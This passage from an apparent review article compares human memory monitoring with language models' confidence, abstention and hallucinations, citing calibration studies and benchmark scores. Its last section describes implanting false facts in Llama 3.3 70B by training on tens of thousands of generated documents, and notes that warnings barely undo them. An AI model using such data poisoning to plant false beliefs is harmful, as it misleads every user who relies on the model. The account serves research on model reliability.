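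On either account, the feeling of knowing offers little protection against false recollection. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that it predicted recognition well when people had given no answer, but not when they had given a wrong one. For example, if someone has answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, their feeling of knowing is a poor guide to whether they would recognize "Canberra" as the correct answer.

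### Asking a model whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make a similar judgment. Before answering a question, the models predicted the probability that they would get it right. The predictions were informative, but less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

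$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

They then checked whether $J$ was higher for questions that the model answered correctly. The AUROC was 0.52 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, little better than guessing, and 0.82 for one with 32 billion. However, the models were strongly biased towards "yes". On 1,000 trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model judged that it could answer 68% of the questions it got wrong, and that it could not answer 12% of those it got right.

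Fu and colleagues also looked for the layers that mattered to this judgment. They disrupted the subject of each question, then restored the model's original hidden states one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the model brought back the original judgment most strongly. Earlier work had located the recall of facts about a third of the way through. This order would fit a judgment made after some retrieval, as in Koriat's account. But restoring a late hidden state might also bring back the judgment because the model has already computed its "yes" or "no" answer by then.

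Hart asked people only about answers they had just failed to recall, whereas Fu and colleagues asked models about every question. A test closer to Hart's would take only the questions a model had failed, ask whether it would recognise each answer, and then have it choose from a list. Models should recognise some of these answers, since Calderon and colleagues found that they could often choose an answer from a list when they could not produce it.

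### Judgments of learning

In Nelson and Narens's experiment, the students who kept studying until they felt sure were relying on judgments of learning. These judgments depend on cues such as how closely the items are related, and people usually expect to remember related items better.

*Judgment of Learning* (Huff and Ulakci, 2024) compared people's memorability ratings with those of three OpenAI models, the most recent being GPT-4o. The study used sentences that are easy to misread, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Each came after a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf"). The 78 participants each read 22 pairs and rated how memorable the second sentence was from 1 to 10. They then tried to recognise those sentences among 22 new ones. Each model rated every pair 100 times.

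People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, whether or not the first sentence fitted. No model's ratings were reliably related to which sentences people recognised. Huff and Ulakci did not test the models' own memory, although the survey by Liu and colleagues describes the result as a failure by models to predict their own future memory.

The comparison also favoured the people, who were predicting their own memory and knew how carefully they had read each sentence. They might have done little better than the models at predicting a stranger's memory. The study therefore shows that these models could not predict which sentences an individual would recognise, but not whether a model can monitor its own learning.

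That question is hard to ask about text in a conversation, because the model can usually still attend to that text during the test. It makes more sense for facts that a model learns through training. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new answers and asked them before and after training which questions they could answer. This tests whether a model's judgment keeps up with its learning, although it concerns present knowledge rather than future memory.

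| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC of judgment before | AUROC of judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

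Every model answered more questions correctly after training, but six of the seven became less accurate at judging what they knew. Some models underestimated what they had learned, while the larger Qwen models became more likely to claim knowledge they lacked. The drops were mostly small, but the 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to tell what it knew.

### Confidence after answering

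People can also estimate their own performance better after doing the task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by the psychologist Trent Cash and colleagues, in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after tasks such as predicting Academy Award winners and identifying drawings. Both groups expected to do better than they did, and their success rates were fairly similar. Only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16.

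The description does not mention any feedback, so people seem to have noticed for themselves that they were doing badly. A model could in principle do the same, since its answers and any hedges in them remain in the conversation.

An earlier report on the project, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), shows why an average estimate is not enough. In it, people and two chatbots predicted the results of American football games. ChatGPT's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while people were slightly underconfident. But in every group, confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were right. The researchers measured this with gamma, which is based on pairs of one right and one wrong prediction with different confidence ratings. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the right prediction had the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong one did.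 The values ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, so the right prediction had the higher rating in only 53% to 62% of these pairs.

Predicting football results is also a poor test of memory, because the games have not happened yet. Liu and colleagues warn that such comparisons between people and models tend to use fewer than 50 examples, so small differences between the groups mean little.

Whether a person or model looks overconfident also depends on how hard the test is and how researchers ask about confidence. Someone who is always about 75% confident will seem overconfident on a test where they get 60% right and underconfident on one where they get 90% right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking models for their confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt, reduced overconfidence and made their ratings respond to difficulty in a more human-like way.

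### Calibrated but uninformative

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every group. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) uses two imaginary models to show what this measure misses.

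| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence in right answers | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 90% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B's ECE comes from a gap of 5 points on the 80% of answers that are right and a gap of 60 points on the 20% that are wrong: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Model B is far more useful for catching false recollections because its confidence identifies every error, and anyone who knew this pattern could correct the numbers.

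Model B has metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates one's right answers from one's wrong ones. AUROC measures it directly, but the score also depends on how good the underlying memory is.

To see why, suppose a person decides whether each word on a test is old or new by comparing a feeling of familiarity with a cut-off, and is more confident when the feeling is further from the cut-off. If they monitor their memory perfectly and their d′ is 1, they will get about 69% of the answers right, and their confidence will have an AUROC of about 0.66. If their d′ is 2, they will get about 84% right, and the AUROC will be about 0.80. Monitoring is perfect in both cases, so the AUROC rises only because stronger evidence leaves fewer errors, and those errors mostly fall near the cut-off, where confidence is low.

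### Separating monitoring from memory

Memory researchers correct for this with meta-d′. It is the d′ that a person with perfect monitoring would need to produce the observed relationship between confidence and accuracy. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If someone has a d′ of 2 but their confidence is only as informative as that of a perfect monitor with a d′ of 1, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the choice. The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on extra information, such as a doubt that arises after the choice.

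This helps to interpret the failures with related lures. Roediger and McDermott's students could barely tell studied words from related lures (d′ was close to 0), so even perfect monitoring of the evidence in their memory would have given them little warning. Similarly, when confidence measures score poorly on associated hallucinations, the model may lack the evidence to detect them rather than fail to use it. The ratio would not help here, because dividing by a d′ so close to zero gives unstable results.

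Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, adapted the ratio to language models. They took eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from mathematics to medicine, and reduced each question to two options. They calculated each model's d′ from its answers, then fitted the d′ that a model with ideal monitoring would need to produce the same confidence ratings, and divided this by the actual d′. The table shows the average scores for three ways of measuring confidence.

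| Model | States its confidence | Rates several candidate answers | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Better models scored higher, but the method of measuring confidence mattered at least as much as the model. The best method was to have a program outside the model calculate the agreement between the model's repeated answers. GPT-4 scored half as high when it had to state its own confidence. Combinations of model and method that scored higher also tended to do better on a separate test of when to decline to answer.

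Wang and colleagues' main evidence that they separated monitoring from skill is that scores hardly varied between subject areas. GPT-3.5's stated confidence scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight sets of questions. The model's monitoring could be equally good everywhere, but a measure that barely responded to the data would also produce such uniform scores. People's monitoring differs between kinds of task, so the uniformity is a little suspicious.

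More recent work casts doubt on the ratio. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′ where possible, but notes that researchers have disputed whether the ratio is independent of skill. Cacioli makes the more basic objection that open-ended questions have no pair of options from which to calculate d′. If researchers use right and wrong answers in place of the two options, they calculate both halves of the ratio from the same data, which pushes it towards 1 however good the monitoring is. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the study and withdrew the ratios.

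The revised study measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The result is 0 if confidence does not distinguish correct answers from errors and 1 if it always does. Cacioli calculated it for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of each answer as the confidence. On 5,000 trivia questions, the scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 (AUROC 0.76) to 0.30 for the version of Llama 3 without chat training (AUROC 0.85). Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma and from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, whereas Wang and colleagues found uniform scores.

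Errors in grading can distort these results. Cacioli's original software rejected 53% of the answers human judges accepted from one model, and 26% of those from another, because it often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. After the grading was corrected, Mistral's confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative, and an apparent pattern of less accurate models having more informative confidence disappeared.

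For more capable models, Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dai that included GPT-5.2. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the ratings fell on three values, so the ratings ranked answers only coarsely. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. The ratios calculated from stated confidence ranged from about 0.62 to 0.92, well above GPT-4's score of 0.36 in Wang and colleagues' test. But the tests used different questions and methods, and Cacioli's objection would apply to any ratios based on open-ended answers.

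### Tests that avoid self-report

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on models' stated confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that the true test is whether a model can express its uncertainty in words, because otherwise an outside observer is doing the monitoring. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, distrusts such statements because the training text contains so many human descriptions of doubt that a model can produce a convincing one without using any internal signal.

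Ackerman instead borrowed from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. To maximise the team's score, the model should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025.

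A model could do well at this game just by recognising questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for question features such as length and topic and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. The relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

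A model can score poorly on this measure because its signal is poor or because it fails to use that signal. When Ackerman compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's earlier answers, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model on multiple-choice questions. Some models therefore seem to use information about their own uncertainty, although Ackerman did not alter that uncertainty to see whether the decisions changed.

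The models often relied on misleading cues as well. Several passed on more questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the score the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its previous answer, which it can't see, was wrong, and has to answer the question again. To succeed, it needs to work out what it would have said and choose something else. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their previous answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best changed only about half as much as they should have. Random guessing, choosing implausible options and adding noise could not explain the results of GPT-4.1,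 GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Both games test whether a model acts on a signal. Ackerman did not run them with people, so the low scores do not show that models are worse than people at these tasks.

### Effects of chat training and long reasoning

Chat training can change how willing a model is to answer without changing how well it monitors itself. In the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models were almost always too reluctant to delegate questions, GPT-5 most of all. Its poor result may therefore be due more to a habit of answering than to a lack of information about its own confidence.

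Chat training's effect on the signal itself is less clear. Liu and colleagues repeat a finding from Cacioli's earlier work that chat training weakened monitoring on science questions, but that finding depended on the ratios Cacioli has withdrawn. In the corrected results, Llama 3's confidence was slightly less informative after chat training on one set of questions (0.26 compared with 0.30) and slightly more informative on the other (0.16 compared with 0.15).

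Training a model specifically to judge what it can answer improves that judgment. Fu and colleagues saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at several stages as it learned new facts, and trained the model to predict which questions each copy could answer. This training and a final stage that rewarded the model for judging correctly before answering raised the AUROC on new questions from 0.60 to 0.81. The model still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. After two more rounds of new facts, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 unless the researchers retrained the judgment each time.

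Models that reason at length often answer more accurately, but their confidence does not necessarily become more informative. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to assess their own answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning models had the best metacognitive sensitivity. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the result may not apply to recalling facts. Liu and colleagues also cite Barkan and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

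One possible reason is that reasoning pushes confidence towards the extremes. Ackerman found that models in reasoning mode tended to settle on one option with near certainty, which left little variation in confidence to separate doubtful answers from secure ones. Fu and colleagues found a similar trend when they interrupted a Qwen model at different points in its solutions to maths problems and asked whether it could solve them. The more it had written, the closer its judgments moved to a definite "yes" or "no". This resembles Koriat's finding that people feel surer as more comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. Fu and colleagues compared the early judgments with the model's final judgment rather than with its success at solving the problem, so the judgments may not have become more accurate as they became more certain.

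## Deciding whether to report a memory

A model can have good reason to doubt an answer and still give it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Because its answers varied so much, the model had probably spread its probability over many dates, so it had information that could have led it to decline.

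Noticing that a memory is doubtful and withholding it are separate steps, which Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control. A student who is unsure whether they heard "sleep" may still write it down if there is no penalty for wrong words.

### A threshold for answering

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes how people decide whether to report a memory. Asked a question, a person retrieves their best answer and estimates the probability that it is right. They give the answer if that probability reaches a threshold, called the response criterion, and otherwise say they don't know. The threshold depends on what they stand to gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one, so a witness under oath should set it higher than a contestant in a pub quiz.

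To test this account, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions. They earned one shekel for a right answer and lost either one shekel or ten for a wrong one. The table shows the results for students who had to recall the answers rather than choose from a list.

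| Condition | Questions answered correctly | Given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Could skip, errors cost 1 shekel | 38.0% | 76.4% |
| Could skip, errors cost 10 shekels | 38.5% | 88.1% |

The students became more accurate the second time by withholding doubtful answers, including some that were right. They did not remember more, since only about 1% of their answers changed. The table shows no drop in correct answers under the larger penalty only because the students who faced it had known slightly more to begin with. After adjusting for this, and including the students who chose from a list, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%.

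Each student's estimated threshold was the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. It averaged 0.61 with the small penalty and 0.84 with the large one. A fixed threshold for each student correctly predicted 92% of their decisions.

Withholding answers improves accuracy only if people are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In a second experiment, 30 students answered some questions that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony" (Schubert, though many people answer Mozart or Beethoven). The option to skip raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the misleading ones. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because accuracy rose from 11.2% to 63.0% on ordinary questions that were just as hard.

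The students used similar confidence thresholds for both kinds of question (0.68 and 0.63), so they were controlling their answers in the usual way, but their confidence did little to help them decide which answers to withhold. A model with a strong false association has the same problem, because its wrong answer will pass almost any threshold.

### Familiar questions and "don't know"

People also say "don't know" less often when part of the question is familiar. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues had students rate the pleasantness of a long list of words and then study 60 word pairs, half of which began with a word from the list. During the test, students saw the first word of each pair with three possible partners, and either chose one or answered "don't know".

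In the first experiment, students answered "don't know" for 24% of the pairs whose first word they had rated and 30% of the others. The next two experiments produced similar gaps (33% compared with 37%, and 29% compared with 35%). Rating the first word gave students no information about the second. Familiarity strengthens the feeling of knowing without improving recall, and here it also seems to have made students more willing to answer. In the last of the seven experiments, the gap almost disappeared when the test did not show the first word again (38% compared with 39%).

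Familiarity may affect Claude 3.5 Haiku in a similar way, since its features for known names suppress its default refusal even when it lacks the requested fact.

### Tests that reward guessing

If payoffs set the threshold, a model's willingness to guess may depend on how developers score it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with false details.

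They propose that each question should state a confidence target, $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability that an answer is right is $p$, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when this is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives

$$p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

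The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. When $t$ is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline.

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Both have a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. One model always answers, while the other declines whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

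| | Always answers | Declines below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 57 |
| Wrong | 31 | 3 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 69 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −24 | 48 |

The models have the same knowledge and equally good information about their own uncertainty, but ordinary scoring favours the one that ignores that information.

The same rule gives Koriat and Goldsmith's students a best threshold $t$ of 0.5 when the penalty equals the reward, and 10/11, or about 0.91, when the penalty is ten times as large. The students did raise their threshold with the penalty, but only from 0.61 to 0.84. They seem to have been a little too cautious when the penalty was low and too bold when it was high.

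Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. A model given the target could adjust its caution, and researchers could check whether it did by comparing its errors at different targets. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass this test.

Scoring is only part of their explanation. A model also has to guess some facts, such as birthdays, because it can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model without chat training to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Chat training could then teach it to decline, but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason not to teach this. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks. To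 measure the effect, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Errors and abstentions in current models

Some benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a $t$ of 0.5. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

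The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

The Gemini models evidently gave fewer right answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 took the top three places, and the lowest of them had a net score of 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less could have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly.

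| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 65% | at most about 4% | at least about 34% |

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable's score would fall to about 79 − 36 = 43, and Gemini would beat it by answering just half of the questions correctly. Either model might behave differently if the instructions mentioned the penalty.

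As with the invented terms in *PhantomBench*, a low rate may only mean that a model often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, just behind the Gemini models. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Such models presumably know few of the answers and decline most of the questions.

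On the earlier version, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or partly answered 9%. Fable 5.2 made half as many errors, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy. It did not decline more often, so most of the improvement probably came from greater knowledge. This comparison is only approximate because the questions were not the same.

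Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its GPT-6 Astra launch post within a few hours. It lowered Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. These rates are comparable with Gemini's 4% only if both tests use similar questions and calculate the rate in the same way.

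### What it costs to remove errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This must be true, since a model that declined every question would never be wrong. But the number of right answers a model has to withhold to avoid errors depends on how well its uncertainty identifies those errors.

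In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, a person whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones can withhold every error without losing any right answers. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, withholding answers loses right ones without making the remaining answers more accurate.

Language models fall between these extremes. Yona and colleagues reviewed published tests on factual questions and found that confidence usually separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant losing about half of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95.

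In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations mainly to the threshold, while Yona and colleagues attribute them mainly to monitoring. Disappointing training results support the second view. For example, Cheang and colleagues' model did not learn to refuse questions it had answered incorrectly without also refusing many it had answered correctly. Yona and colleagues cite a study by Joglekar and others in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations, and conclude that training cannot make a model report errors that it does not represent internally.

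Both explanations are probably right, but for different errors. DeepSeek's guesses at a birthday varied so much that its threshold seems too lax. If a model consistently gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, its monitoring is at fault, and a stricter threshold would remove many correct answers before it removed that one.

A lower error rate could come from either better monitoring or a stricter threshold. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how many right answers a model keeps at each error rate. Better monitoring would raise the whole curve, while changing the threshold would only move the model along it. The benchmark figures for Fable and Gemini give only one point per model, so they cannot show which model has the better curve.

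### Putting doubt into words

A model can give an uncertain answer with a warning, instead of stating it flatly or withholding it. Suppose it has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. Withholding them all would avoid about 40 errors but lose about 60 right answers. If the model gives them with a warning, the reader can decide whether to rely on them. A 60% chance might be good enough for choosing a film, but it is not good enough for checking the dose of a medicine.

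Yona and colleagues call for this kind of answer and propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. They want a model's wording to reflect its internal uncertainty, which they define by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. Koriat's theory of human confidence uses much the same quantity. By this standard, a model that answers "Honolulu" six times out of ten should say that it thinks Obama was born there but is not sure. If it hedged every answer the same way, readers could not tell which ones to doubt.

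People can also express doubt by being less precise. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe how people balance accuracy against informativeness by choosing which facts to report and how much detail to give. Someone unsure of a birthday might say "some time in autumn" instead of "30 September". Right-or-wrong scoring also discourages vague answers, because they usually earn no credit.

Matching a model's words to its internal uncertainty should be easier than eliminating its errors, since the model does not need to know whether its answer is true. Yet Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically sound sure of answers they would be likely to contradict if asked again. Liu and colleagues' survey also lists cases in which a model's final answer conflicts with its written reasoning. According to the same survey, prompting a model to reflect on its own thinking made its statements of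 uncertainty match its internal uncertainty more closely.

Training a model to decide whether to report a memory is difficult because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows. The example answers stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. If the example answer is "I don't know" but the model does know the fact, it learns to express doubt it does not have. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, and appear to monitor its memory without doing so.

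Some people may prefer decisive answers, and frequent hedges could make a model tiresome to use. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can attach its doubt to a single date or line of code and state the rest plainly. A more serious limitation is that hedging an error doesn't correct it, so the new definition could reduce the number of "hallucinations" without making any answer more accurate. The benefit depends on whether readers notice the hedge and act on it.

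Faithful wording also doesn't help readers spot an error that a model makes consistently. If the model wrongly answered "Chicago" all ten times, it would meet this standard by stating that answer without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

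## False facts implanted by training

When a model makes an error of its own, researchers can rarely tell how the error got into its weights or whether the model ever had the right answer. They can avoid both problems by training a model on text that asserts a false statement they chose, then comparing its answers and hidden states before and after. Since the 1990s, psychologists have similarly persuaded people that an invented event took place in their childhood.

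### Implanting childhood memories

In a typical study, researchers tell an adult that family members have described several events from the adult's childhood. One of the events is invented, such as a hot-air balloon ride or spilling a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. Over two or three interviews, usually within about a week, an interviewer encourages the person to remember each event, often by picturing it.

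Published success rates for implanting false memories in people range from 0% to 65%, partly because researchers have defined a false memory in different ways. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) therefore scored transcripts from 423 people by the same rules in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*. A report counted as a false memory only if the person accepted the event, described an image of it and added details that the interviewer had not supplied.

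| Final report of the invented event | Share of people |
|---|---|
| False memory | 30.4% |
| Accepted the event to some degree, but no memory | 23.0% |
| Vivid account, but denied remembering the event | 10.4% |
| Neither accepted nor remembered it | 36.2% |

Some people gave a vivid account of the event but denied remembering it, and metamemory seems to have protected them from forming a false memory. The details they added fitted the event about as closely as those in the fullest false memories, but their accounts were less coherent, which may have helped them recognise that they were imagining.

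Researchers disagree about how often people come to remember an invented event. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, estimate that 47% of people have some experience of remembering the event, but that only 15% have a full memory by Brewin and Andrews's definition. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, reply that the true figure is higher and that false memories become richer and more common with each interview. In an experiment by Hyman and colleagues, described in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, nobody remembered the invented event at the first interview, but 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% at the third.

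People more easily come to believe or remember invented events when those events are plausible. In *Planting False Childhood Memories*, 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish students heard about two invented events, one involving a Catholic ritual and one a Jewish ritual. Seven Catholics and no Jews remembered only the Catholic event, while three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish event. These numbers are small, but PsyPost's *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* reports a similar result from a more recent experiment, in which up to 52% of people came to believe in a highly plausible event that had supposedly happened once, compared with 10% for an implausible one.

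### Training a model on a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they gave another language model a description of a world in which it was true, and that model wrote 40,000 documents supporting the fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

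The facts came in four grades of plausibility, which depended on how much the model had already learned that contradicted them.

| Grade | Example of a false fact | Conflicting knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
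| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean that a model applies a fact in related reasoning, keeps to it under scrutiny, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. For comparison, they gave the original Llama a persuasive prompt asserting each fact instead of training it on the fact.

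Researchers also tested whether models used the false facts in related reasoning, by giving them tasks that depended on a fact without mentioning it. For example, a model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Trained models generally used the false facts, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Models that were prompted with the false facts did so too, so this test cannot distinguish belief from following instructions.

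When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but was less likely to apply the fact elsewhere. A model can thus learn to repeat a claim without connecting it to much of its other knowledge.

As with people, plausibility mattered. The higher the probability the original model assigned to a false answer, the more firmly training implanted it, and this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own ratings of the facts' plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted less well how firmly they were implanted. Its probabilities therefore contained information about its resistance to a falsehood, and the model did not express this information well when asked.

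### Warning the model that it was misled

People can give up an implanted memory when they learn how it arose. *Unringing the bell* reports a successful debriefing after a study that implanted memories, and describes a method that Oeberst and colleagues developed. At the end of the last interview, they reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and explained that people reconstruct the past when they remember it. In effect, they prompted participants to do source monitoring.

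Slocum and colleagues warned their models more bluntly, telling each one that it had just learned something false in training and should answer from common sense and first principles. The warning barely reduced belief in the implanted facts. One model had learned that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, though they actually rejected the proposal. After the warning, it still answered that the proposal had passed by 52% to 48%. Given the same warning, the prompted model correctly said the proposal had failed, presumably because its weights still favoured the correct answer.

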